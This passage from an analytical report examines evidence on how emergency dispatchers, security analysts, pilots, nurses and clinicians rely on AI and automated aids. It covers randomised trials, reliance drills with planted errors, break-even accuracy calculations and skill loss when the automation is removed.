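The TalTech thesis contains very little about accuracy. Yusifbayli knew the right classification of every incident and planned to check the analysts' answers against it, but reported only their opinions. The analysts rated Copilot 4.2 out of 5 for helping them classify incidents correctly. Opinions like these carry little weight, given the 38 imagined minutes in the Copilot trial. An analyst who closes a case in 11 minutes instead of 27 may have worked more efficiently or may have stopped looking too soon.

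Scoring is even harder when a problem has no single right answer. In 2025 the US Air Force compared human-only crews with machine-assisted ones in its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software can list many possible actions within seconds, so measures like the time to the first option or the number of options are likely to favour the assisted crews. Whether a crew chose a workable action in time matters more, and experts who do not know which crews had machine assistance can judge this most fairly.

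### AI alerts for emergency dispatchers

The security studies used invented or reused incidents, but Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, ran their trial on live calls to Copenhagen's emergency number between September 2018 and December 2019. When a person's heart stops, the dispatcher has to recognise it from what a bystander says and explain how to give chest compressions. Survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without compressions, according to *To explain or not to explain?*, an article on AI in clinical decisions.

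A machine-learning model analysed the calls and updated its estimate every second. When it flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly either showed the dispatcher an alert or suppressed it. Dispatchers who saw an alert could ignore it, or follow it and immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician. All of the centre's dispatchers took part, about 70% of them nurses and the rest paramedics. The researchers, several of whom worked for the ambulance service, then used the national cardiac arrest registry to identify the patients who had had a cardiac arrest.

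The model was better than the dispatchers at finding cardiac arrests. Of the 1,110 arrests among the calls it processed, it detected 85.0% and the dispatchers 77.5%. But the alerts made little difference to what dispatchers did:

| Confirmed cardiac arrests | Alert shown (318 calls) | Alert suppressed (336 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
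| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but that does not prove the alerts were useless. A rough calculation from the published numbers suggests that the true effect on recognition could be anywhere from 2 percentage points worse to 7 points better. Even a 3-point gain would be worthwhile in an emergency this deadly, but the trial was too small to detect one reliably.

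### Why an accurate model may change little

The Copenhagen dispatchers had little room to improve in the trial. It included only calls in which the model had raised an alert, and unaided dispatchers already recognised 90.5% of arrests in those calls, compared with 77.5% overall. Presumably, many of the words that triggered the model's alert also helped the dispatcher recognise the arrest. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a difference of 10 percentage points, because the model had outperformed dispatchers by that much in earlier tests, but an increase from 90.5% could be at most 9.5 points.

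An exercise that measures a responder's accuracy and a model's accuracy separately does not show how much the responder will gain from the model. That depends on how often the model is right when the responder would have been wrong. If each is right 80% of the time but they fail on the same cases, the responder may gain nothing from the model.

The alerts also came too late to save much time. On average, the model raised its alert about 1.4 minutes into the call, and dispatchers who saw it recognised the arrest 20 seconds later. When the system suppressed the alert, they recognised the arrest 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Acting on every alert at once would have saved about 20 seconds, but dispatchers seem to have kept asking their own questions until they were satisfied.

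The dispatchers had good reason to be wary of the alerts. In the calls where they could see them, 2,122 of 2,581 alerts (82%) were false. Cardiac arrests made up only 0.7% of the calls, so even a model that wrongly flags just 2.6% of the other calls will produce many more false alerts than true ones. A dispatcher who learns from experience that most alerts are false will give the next one less weight.

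Even so, the 22 arrests that dispatchers missed with a correct alert on the screen were under-reliance in the sense defined earlier. Whether the dispatchers should have followed every alert depends on the consequences of false alerts. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that with full compliance in both groups, dispatchers would have recognized 54 more arrests and sent out 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 extra ambulance journeys for each additional arrest recognized. Whether a city would accept this might depend on how often it runs out of ambulances.

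The form of the alert probably mattered too. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* points out that the system did not explain its predictions. An alert that quoted the caller's words about strange breathing would have given the dispatcher something to ask about. Without that, the dispatcher could only accept or ignore the alert. Blomberg and colleagues also regret not having trained the dispatchers more. The same dispatchers handled calls in both groups and may have learned from the alerts to recognise arrests better even without an alert, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

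The lack of room for improvement probably best explains the disappointing main result. The false alerts better explain why dispatchers missed 22 arrests after the model had detected them.

In more recent emergency department research, good predictions also rarely changed decisions. According to ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026), a machine-learning score predicted how patients would fare at least as well as clinicians' intuition did, but it changed the treatment plan of only 1 of 644 patients in the group that received it. Admissions, length of stay and use of intensive care were similar with and without the score. Knowing that a patient is at high risk may not help much if the clinician already suspects it, or if the score doesn't indicate what to do differently.

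It may therefore help to use AI where its output bears directly on a hard choice responders face. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, a randomised trial at two sites in Sweden during periods when more patients needed ambulances than there were ambulances available. For some low-priority patients, the dispatch centre used a machine-learning risk score to help decide who should get the next ambulance, and for others it followed its normal practice. Ranking patients by risk addresses that decision directly, whereas the Copenhagen alerts mostly gave dispatchers information they were about to work out anyway.

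Trials like these are still needed. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026), a review of international research, calls for more prospective evaluation in real conditions before services adopt AI for routine use.

### What an average gain can hide

A fair comparison with and without AI measures the average effect of having the tool. If responders are randomly assigned to work with or without it, and the groups are large enough, a clear difference in their results is good evidence that the tool caused it. Managers need to know this effect when deciding whether to buy the tool or keep paying for it. The result applies to the version of the tool, the kind of responder and the mix of incidents tested. If the exercise contains only incidents that suit the AI, it will overestimate the average effect.

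The average does not reveal whether people over-rely on the tool, because it combines two effects that can point in opposite directions. Suppose that an AI is right in a proportion *p* of cases. It raises the responders' success rate by *G* when it is right and lowers it by *L* when it is wrong. Then:

average effect = *p* × *G* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

Over-reliance shows up in *L*, but a large *G* can easily hide it in the average. If the AI is right 95% of the time, adds 10 percentage points when it is right and subtracts 50 when it is wrong, the average effect is still a gain of 7 points. The problem gets worse as AI improves, because *L* has less effect on the average as *p* approaches 1, even if responders have stopped checking the AI altogether.

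In Bono's trial, for example, the agent had judged all 93 emails in the original sample correctly, so Bono planted errors by giving some emails a false verdict, attributed to the agent, and a plausible reason for it. Each queue contained two of these emails, a malicious one marked harmless and a harmless one marked malicious. The results below are for analysts who had no AI and those who saw the agent's verdicts.

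| Emails in each queue of 25 | Correct without the agent | Correct with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 19 harmless, agent right | 65% | 86% |
| 4 malicious, agent right | 82% | 88% |
| 1 malicious, agent wrong | 83% | 54% |
| 1 harmless, agent wrong | 52% | 46% |
| All 25 (calculated from the rows above) | 68% | 83% |

The agent raised the average number of emails that analysts classified correctly from about 17 to 21. But when it called a malicious email harmless, analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for those who had no AI. Because analysts were randomly assigned to see the verdicts or not, the difference of 29 percentage points is good evidence of over-reliance.

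These misses barely lowered the aided analysts' overall score, which would have risen only from 83% to 85% if they had caught these attacks as often as the unaided analysts did. Almost all of the aided group's gain came from the 19 harmless emails, which unaided analysts often mistook for attacks. So an analyst who tended to believe the agent when it called an email harmless would have done better on most of the queue but worse on the most important email. The two groups caught about the same number of the five malicious emails, 4.1 on average.

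Bono concludes instead that the agent may as well close the emails it calls harmless, since analysts mostly agree with it and gain little by reviewing them. This would save a lot of time, and Bono found no statistically significant loss in the share of attacks caught, even when assuming that the agent missed one in five. But analysts in the trial still caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had wrongly cleared, and nobody would catch these if the agent closed the emails itself. Whether the time saved justifies missing them depends on how often the agent misses an attack and how much damage one can do. Such misses would not be rare, since the one-in-five assumption was close to what Microsoft had measured internally on large samples.

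Bono also reports that analysts did not accept the agent's malicious verdicts uncritically, and the data support this. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the aided analysts accepted the mistake only slightly more often than the unaided analysts made it themselves, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This finding applies only to malicious verdicts. People may check an AI's alarms carefully and still trust it when it raises none, so an exercise needs to include both false alarms and missed threats.

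If Bono had used only the agent's real verdicts, the trial would have shown the gain and no sign of over-reliance, because there would have been no wrong advice to follow. Any comparison that uses only sound AI data has this limitation. Virtualization Review overlooked it when it took similar confidence ratings in the Dropzone study as a sign that the improvement came from real efficiency and not from over-reliance. Participants with and without the tool rated their confidence in their findings at 3.6 to 3.7 on a four-point scale, but about a third of the unaided participants' conclusions were wrong, so confidence was a poor guide to the quality of anyone's judgement.

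The study's accuracy figures also can't distinguish over-reliance on the AI from under-reliance. On the failed logins, 15% of the participants with Dropzone reached the wrong conclusion, which could reflect either problem, and the two call for opposite remedies. To tell them apart, the organisers would need to record both the AI's output for each participant and the participant's conclusion.

A small average effect is no more reassuring. The Copenhagen trial compared only calls in which the model had raised an alert, so it left out the 15% of arrests that the model missed. It therefore cannot show whether dispatchers made errors of omission by being less attentive to signs of an arrest when there was no alert. The trial's conditions may have given them some protection from this, because the model was out of action for about a quarter of all calls and dispatchers could not tell whether it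 was running during a call without an alert. Dispatchers with a more dependable system might come to assume that there is no arrest when they see no alert.

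## Exercises in which the AI data are wrong

Organisers can test how responders handle bad AI data by planting a mistake in the output of a system that usually works, or by picking cases that they know the system gets wrong. Researchers have tried this with pilots, nursing students and clinicians, and many participants followed the wrong output even when they had better evidence.

### The reliance drill

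In a reliance drill, organisers discreetly worsen an AI system's output to see whether users follow it. Participants do not know which output is false. Hunter and colleagues restrict the definition to problems that the user would solve better alone.

A senior doctor might put one small but important mistake into the diagnoses that a language model gives medical students, and ask the students to report anything wrong. When organisers need many errors, having the model write them is quicker. Hunter and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using an exam question about a patient with a widely split second heart sound. The model usually gave the right answer, a hole between the heart's upper chambers. When told to give a false answer and make it as convincing as possible, it chose a narrowed valve and added a plausible explanation.

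Users pass the drill if they recognise and reject the mistakes, and organisers flag users who accept the mistakes as potentially over-reliant. The rule for the medical students is stricter: they must report every mistake to pass. These rules can give different results. At the water company, an operator might ignore the AI summary, stop the dosing pump and never mention that the summary was wrong. The operator would have handled the incident well but would fail a test of reporting. Reporting also matters because colleagues may be reading the same summary, so it makes sense to score it separately from the response to the incident.

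Hunter and colleagues compare the drill to simulated phishing, in which a company sends its staff fake scam emails to see who falls for them. Large companies often run these tests themselves, while smaller ones hire specialists. Reliance drills could develop in the same way. Hunter and colleagues also suggest calling them "simulated AI hallucinations".

They acknowledge that the parallel with phishing tests is imperfect in ways that affect how organisers should read the results. A phishing test needs no comparison group, because an employee who types a password into a fake login page could not have made that mistake without the email. An analyst who misjudges an alert after reading a bad summary, however, might have misjudged it anyway. Employees also usually lose little by deleting a doubtful email, while responders who come to distrust all AI advice lose the benefit of the correct advice.

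### Choosing the error

The planted mistake should not be too obvious, but it has to be serious enough to reveal over-reliance. If the water company's summary named the wrong town, the exercise would test little more than whether anybody had read the summary. If the summary gave the wrong date for the sensor's replacement, the team could overlook the mistake and still respond perfectly. Wrongly blaming the sensor is a better error, because anyone who believes it will do the wrong thing, and because a second sensor and two logs contradict it, which gives responders the evidence they need to catch it by skill.

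How bad the error needs to be depends on the organisation's priorities. A small error is enough for a drill if people could complete the task perfectly given enough time and a single mistake can ruin it. If speed also matters, an AI that makes a small error is not necessarily worse than a slower human. Organisers have to decide how inaccurate the AI must be before its speed no longer makes up for it, and plant errors at least that bad. Hunter and colleagues admit that this threshold is subjective.

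When organisers cannot set a threshold in advance, they can use a range of errors and see which ones participants miss. In a military example, the AI's analysis contains mistakes that range from slightly overemphasising a harmless signal to errors that could cost lives. Missing an obvious mistake is stronger evidence of over-reliance than missing a subtle one. Organisers would do well to vary how obvious a mistake is separately from how serious it is, because a misspelt street name may stand out and do no harm, while a misplaced decimal point in a drug dose is easy to overlook and can kill.

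When a model writes errors on instruction, it may make them more persuasive than its unintended mistakes, and the drill would then measure resistance to deception more than ordinary checking. The errors may also differ between participants, which makes their results hard to compare. Organisers can generate the errors beforehand, keep those that resemble mistakes the system has made, and give everyone the same ones.

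### What a failed drill shows

Suppose an operator accepts the planted mistake. To conclude that this operator over-relies on AI in ordinary work, organisers need four premises:

1. The AI's advice was wrong.
2. The operator reached the wrong conclusion because of the advice.
3. The operator would have done better alone.
4. The operator treats the AI's real mistakes much like the planted one.

Organisers usually know that the advice was wrong, since they wrote it, but they are less certain whether it caused the operator's decision. Timing can help, because an operator who phoned a technician about the sensor before the summary arrived did not get the idea from the summary. A record of which logs the operator opened is also useful, although people sometimes look at contrary evidence without taking it in.

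The weakest premise is that the operator would have done better alone. Hunter and colleagues support it with a general judgement about the task. In their example, doctors use AI to draft emails to patients. They reason that doctors usually give reliable medical information, so any AI mistake that could harm a patient makes the AI worse than the doctor. This may be true of doctors on average but false for a tired doctor at the end of a shift.

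Running a scenario without AI data can check whether wrong AI data caused the mistakes, at least for a group. In Bono's email trial, analysts failed on 54% of the agent's false alarms and 46% of its missed attacks. A drill alone would have found only these similar rates, but the comparison with unaided analysts showed that the agent's verdicts probably caused many of the analysts' missed attacks and few of their mistakes about harmless emails.

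The assumption that people treat planted mistakes like real ones holds only if the exercise is realistic. Participants who know they are in an exercise may look for tricks. Unannounced drills during normal work avoid this, but organisers have to assess the risks first.

Passing a drill is weak evidence as well. A responder who accepts 40% of mistakes of a certain kind will pass a drill with one such mistake 60% of the time. With five, the chance of catching them all falls to about 8% (0.6⁵), assuming the catches are independent. However, five mistakes in a short session may put participants on their guard. Hunter and colleagues suggest a rate of one in a thousand for the doctors' emails. At 20 emails a day, a doctor would meet a planted mistake about once in 50 working days, too rarely for anyone to learn much about that doctor. A group of 50 such doctors would produce about one result a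 day. Drills are therefore much more useful for estimating how often a group misses errors than for judging individuals.

### False fire warnings and silent monitors

Aviation researchers were running experiments with wrong automated advice in the 1990s. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated flights in which they could make errors of both commission and omission. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known test, a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the aircraft's alerting system gave a false warning of an engine fire.

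During preparation, the pilots had been reminded that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway. In a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running. A tabletop exercise would not have revealed this gap between what they said and what they did.

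The false message must have caused these shutdowns, because without it the pilots had no fire to respond to. A false alarm about a healthy engine is like a fake scam email in this respect. An unaided group is essential when the AI misdescribes or omits a real problem, because people may also miss such problems on their own. Aviation Today mentions a separate study with something close to an unaided group, in which 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25% of pilots who used paper checklists. The article gives no sample size, so these figures deserve little weight.

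In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka compared people with and without an automated aid on identical events. Eighty students used a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. They also pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. For half of the students, a monitoring aid announced these events and recommended what to do. The researchers warned this group that the aid could be wrong but that the other instruments were always accurate. Across 100 events, the aid was right 88 times, failed to announce an event 6 times, and gave a wrong instruction 6 times. The percentages below come from the average scores in the report.

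| Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 94% | 82% |
| 6 on which the aid stayed silent | 59% | 97% |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 35% | 100% |
| All 100 | 89% | 84% |

The 100% is derived from the unaided group's total score; these students received no wrong instructions. In one place the report gives 65% instead of 59% for the silent events, but aided participants missed an average of 2.44 of the 6, so they caught 59%.

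The aid raised the overall score by 5 points but made students much worse on the events where it failed. This happened even though they underestimated the aid, thinking on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. Students who thought it gave more wrong instructions did make fewer errors.

In a follow-up experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the second person shared responsibility for monitoring. The pairs made about as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone, and adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no measurable difference. The participants were earning course credit, and a practised crew might do better. Still, an organisation should not assume that a team will catch what a lone analyst misses unless its exercises have shown this.

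### Biased advice in mental health emergencies

AI data can also be wrong because of a bias across many cases, each of which looks reasonable to a responder who sees it alone. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this online with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

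The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it identified him as Muslim. One group had no AI. The others received advice from a language model, which the researchers had either left unbiased or trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some participants received the advice as a recommendation, such as to call for police help. Others saw only a flag, which appeared when the model predicted a risk of violence.

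The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A value of 1 means the man's identity made no difference, and 1.5 means it raised the odds by half.

| Advice | Clinicians: African-American | Clinicians: Muslim | Non-experts: African-American | Non-experts: Muslim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.72 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

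Only the effects of the biased recommendations were statistically significant, and clinical expertise offered little protection against them. Comparison with the group without AI suggests that the participants picked up the bias from the model. Adam and colleagues cannot rule out that participants had a hidden bias at the start, because a plain statement of someone's race or religion may not trigger prejudice as a name, voice or photograph would.

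The flags also weakened good advice. When the unbiased model recommended calling the police, the odds that clinicians did so rose 2.7 times, compared with 1.6 times when it only raised a flag. Its flags had no clear effect on non-experts. Softer wording may therefore reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

A reliance drill with a single planted mistake would not detect this kind of problem, because no single decision reveals it. Organisers would have to compare many decisions on calls that differ only in who the person is, as this experiment did.

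### Joint Activity Testing

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) recommends testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and examining each kind of case separately. This method, called Joint Activity Testing, measures how the combined performance of people and AI changes as the challenges increase. According to *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, by Morey and Rayo, the aim is to anticipate how people and AI together will cope with untested situations. A reliance drill shows whether people catch a particular mistake, while this method can also show how quickly their performance declines as the AI gets worse.

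Most of the laboratory's projects had involved 20 to 30 people, but this study had 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. They took the role of nurses monitoring patients remotely, and each reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care. Every display included the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. There were four versions:

- no AI assistance;
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care;
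- AI annotations that highlighted data relevant to the patient's condition;
- both the prediction and the annotations.

Participants rated their concern for each patient on a scale from 0 to 10. Better performance meant more concern for patients who were heading for an emergency and less for those who were not. When the AI's predictions were most correct, participants performed 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they performed 96% to 120% worse.

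These percentages are changes in performance on the concern ratings, not in the share of patients whom participants judged correctly, which cannot fall by more than 100%. Morey, Rayo and Woods don't give the formula they used to calculate performance, so the meaning of a 120% loss is unclear. If performance is the gap between the average ratings for emergency and non-emergency patients, a 120% loss would turn a gap of 3 points into one of −0.6, meaning that participants worried more about the non-emergency patients. If performance is based on the distance from an ideal rating, the same loss would turn an average error of 2 points into 4.4. Their statement that nurses consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies, and the reverse, fits either calculation. The harm is large in both cases, but these figures are not directly comparable with the percentage-point differences in Bono's trial.

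A reliance drill has to assume that wrong AI data can impair people's performance, and Morey and colleagues found this effect in nurses. The algorithm struggled with some cases that unaided nurses handled easily, and on those cases its misleading predictions made nurses do worse than they would have done alone. Morey and colleagues report that participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, and they attribute the losses to this rather than to laziness or a conscious decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

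The annotations highlighted data that participants needed to check the prediction, but adding them made no significant difference, even when those data did not support the prediction. In Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), Rayo explains that the prediction, a solid red bar, "roundly overwhelmed" any effect of the annotations. One likely reason is that participants could turn a percentage directly into a concern rating, such as 10% into a low rating, but had to interpret the annotations. The annotations also came from the AI, so they did not provide an independent check. On their own, they helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, as the predictions did, but the effect was weaker.

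This makes it risky to conclude from the hotline experiment that descriptive advice is safe. Adam and colleagues consider risk scores similar to their flags because neither tells the user what to do, but the nursing participants followed a risk score closely. The difference may be that the hotline participants still had to decide whom to send after seeing a flag for violence, while the nursing score was close to the rating itself.

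The results apply more to students than to experienced nurses, because only 12 participants had a licence. The researchers accounted for clinical experience in the analysis and report that it does not reliably predict who recovers from AI mistakes. With only ten cases, though, the largest losses may depend on very few patients. The participants also gave ratings rather than acting. A nurse on a ward could examine the patient before deciding, and might notice what the prediction had missed.

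### How accurate the AI must be to help

Morey and colleagues want separate results for cases where the AI fails because, as explained earlier, an average gain can hide large losses on those cases. Suppose responders handle 80% of incidents correctly without AI. With it, they handle 92% correctly when the AI is right and 40% when it is wrong. The AI is right 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 incidents:

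| | Incidents | Correct without AI | Correct with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 950 | 760 | 874 |
| AI wrong | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 894 (89.4%) |

The average rises by 9.4 percentage points, while the number of successes on the AI's errors falls by half.

The same numbers show how accurate the AI must be to help on average. If it is right in a proportion *p* of incidents, the aided and unaided teams do equally well when:

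92*p* + 40(1 − *p*) = 80

52*p* = 40

*p* = 40/52 ≈ 77%

The break-even accuracy is *L*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain when the AI is right and *L* is the loss when it is wrong. Here *G* is 12 points and *L* is 40.

This calculation treats all failures as equally harmful. Suppose a failure on an incident that the AI gets wrong does *k* times as much harm as any other failure, perhaps because the AI's mistakes tend to be missed attacks. The loss *L* is then multiplied by *k*, and the break-even accuracy becomes *kL*/(*G* + *kL*).

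| Relative cost of a failure when the AI is wrong (*k*) | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 77% |
| 2 | 87% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 10 | 97% |
| 20 | 99% |

An AI that is right 95% of the time is no longer worthwhile once *k* exceeds 5.7. A value that high is quite possible in security work, since one missed intruder can do far more harm than several needless investigations.

The example also assumes that unaided responders do equally well on the incidents that the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. If the AI fails mostly on incidents that are hard for people too, and unaided responders handle only 50% of these correctly, *L* is just 10 points and the break-even accuracy (with equal costs) drops to 45%. If it fails on easy incidents that people get right 95% of the time, the break-even accuracy rises to 82%. An organisation therefore needs unaided results for the incidents on which the AI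 is wrong, not just an overall unaided score. The formula also treats *G* and *L* as fixed, although people would probably rely less on an AI that was wrong a quarter of the time.

In Skitka's experiment, the aid added about 13 points on the events it got right and subtracted about 52 points on the others, so it had to be right on about 80% of events to break even. It was right on 88%, not far above that threshold, so it helped on average.

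*Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) suggests a lower figure. It combined 12 studies for the US Federal Aviation Administration and estimated that automation improves performance when it is right more than about 65% of the time. The 95% confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so this is only a rough guide. The estimate is also an average over different tasks and doesn't account for some failures being more serious than others.

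Any such threshold depends on which decisions count towards the AI's accuracy. Rein and colleagues wanted to apply theirs to a tool that warns air traffic controllers when two aircraft may come too close. The tool's accuracy was above the confidence interval when they counted many aircraft pairs that it had correctly ignored, and below the interval when they counted none of these. The Copenhagen model for cardiac arrests was right on about 97% of calls, although most of its alerts were false. Rein and colleagues recommend counting a correct output towards accuracy only to the extent that it gives the controller useful information.

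## Exercises in which the AI data are taken away

A scenario without AI data shows how well responders work from the raw evidence. Taking the data away partway through also shows how well they take over a task the AI has been doing, which requires them to work out quickly what it had established and what has changed since.

### Losing the AI midway

In the water company's withdrawal scenario, the AI's summary disappears at 02:40, a quarter of an hour after the first alarm. Suppose the organisers run the incident with three sets of similar teams and get these average times:

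| Scenario | Team stops the dosing pump |
|---|---|
| Aided throughout, with sound data | 02:45 |
| Unaided | 03:05 |
| Withdrawal at 02:40 | 03:15 |

The teams that lost the AI took 30 minutes longer than those that kept it. The unaided teams took 20 minutes longer, so losing the AI midway added 10 minutes compared with never having it. Those 10 minutes are a net delay, because the withdrawal teams also had 13 minutes of correct help before 02:40. A team that had checked each of the AI's findings against the logs and written them down might well have finished ahead of the unaided teams, but one that had only read the latest summary would have to start again with less time left.

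The way the data stop also matters. Everyone knows at once that the AI data are gone if the panel goes blank, but if the last summary stays on the screen and stops updating, the team may act on a description of the plant that is 20 minutes old before it notices the failure. Organisers should decide beforehand which failure to rehearse.

### The out-of-the-loop problem

People who supervise an automated system instead of doing the task themselves can lose track of the situation, which makes them slower or less accurate when they have to take over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem.

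The best-known evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The meta-analysis combined 18 studies that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system that picks an action has a higher degree than one that only highlights information, and one that also carries out the action has a higher degree still. With more automation, people performed better and had less work while the system worked, but when it failed, they performed worse and knew less about the state of what they were supervising. Wickens and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. They acknowledge that few of the studies involved real operators in realistic settings.

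A later experiment found part of this pattern. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students control simulated air traffic. For half the students, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, it moved one of the aircraft to a new altitude by itself. Both versions missed 6 of 30 conflicts without warning. Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the conflicts it had missed, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they resolved. The experiment had no group without automation, so it does not show whether either group did worse than unaided students would have.

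There is less evidence from professionals, and it is disputed. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning had licensed nuclear crews carry out realistic procedures in a full-scale control room simulator. Crews with more automation did no worse when something failed, and their awareness of the situation improved. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

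Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not test the effect, because the automation never failed. It guided crews through procedures for the plant's pressure relief system, and the failure was a valve that did not close. Better guidance could easily help a crew deal with a stuck valve. They also point out that eight crews in each condition were too few to rule out a real difference, and that the crews' own ratings of out-of-the-loop problems did rise with more automation.

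The reply is convincing about this experiment, but the effect remains unproven for expert crews. It also identifies a mistake that exercise organisers could easily make, which is to count a scenario as unaided when the pump fails but the AI keeps working. However dramatic the failure, the team still has the AI, so a good result is no evidence that the team could cope without it.

### Airline pilots without their automation

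Besides losing track of a single incident, people may lose the skill itself over months or years. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) looked for this loss in 16 airline pilots, who flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. A second pilot in the cockpit carried out routine tasks on request but had been told not to point out problems or suggest solutions.

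The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up fairly well. During arrival, they strayed from 2% of their assigned altitudes with full automation and 10% when flying by hand, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at keeping track of the flight. Normally a flight management computer follows the aircraft along its route and shows its position on a map. Without it, they had to navigate by radio beacons and paper charts, as all 16 had learned to do in training. Fifteen tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on the chart, and seven misjudged the point at which a pilot must abandon the landing. Four did not descend to an altitude they had just read aloud. Only one pilot completed the flight without any such error.

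Casner and colleagues also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and then made three instruments or sets of instruments give false readings.

| False reading | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Consequence | Pilots who diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 16 | 11 | 12 left their assigned altitude | 13 |
| Heading indicator | 15 | 10 | 6 left their assigned heading | 9 |
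| All airspeed indicators | 16 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, but many did not follow it up in time. All five who failed to check a second altimeter went off altitude, as did seven of the eleven who checked. Noticing, checking and acting need separate scores, because an exercise that recorded only whether responders had spotted the problem would have given these pilots almost full marks.

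These results show what the pilots could do without automation in 2014. They do not directly show that the pilots had lost skill, because nobody had tested the same pilots before they began flying automated aircraft or compared them with pilots who never had. Casner and colleagues infer the loss from the pilots' training and their lack of practice since. An older study they cite makes this plausible. After four months without flying, pilots in that study had kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their ability to recall procedures and track their position.

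Attention may be part of the explanation. When asked at intervals what they were thinking about, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time with full automation and 7% of the time with the least automation. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (r = 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who keep following the flight while the computer navigates may preserve their skills. Some pilots may also be less attentive in general and make more mistakes with any equipment.

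Many airlines already allow a form of unaided exercise by letting pilots switch off automation on ordinary flights to keep in practice. This usually seems to rehearse the wrong skill. Eleven of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but the flight director on, which calculates and displays the control movements needed. Two sometimes switched off both, and none practised navigating by beacons alone. They therefore mostly practised moving the controls, which they could still do, and did not practise the navigation that gave them trouble. The seven pilots who had at least sometimes rehearsed puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the three faults no better than the others, perhaps because such training covers only a few familiar failures.

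Hand-eye skills can decline without practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) reports a test in which 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand without a flight director. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did. The comparison cannot separate the effect of automation from that of making fewer landings, but either way, an organisation planning exercises cannot assume that someone with a long career can still do the job by hand.

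### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The most discussed evidence of skill loss from AI comes from four Polish clinics. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors who examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Each had done more than 2,000 examinations. In late 2021 the clinics began using an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The clinics were taking part in a trial that automatically turned the AI on for some days and off for others, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

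| Period | AI | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| About three months before the AI arrived | None | 795 | 28.4% |
| About three months after | Off that day | 648 | 22.4% |
| About three months after | On that day | 734 | 25.3% |

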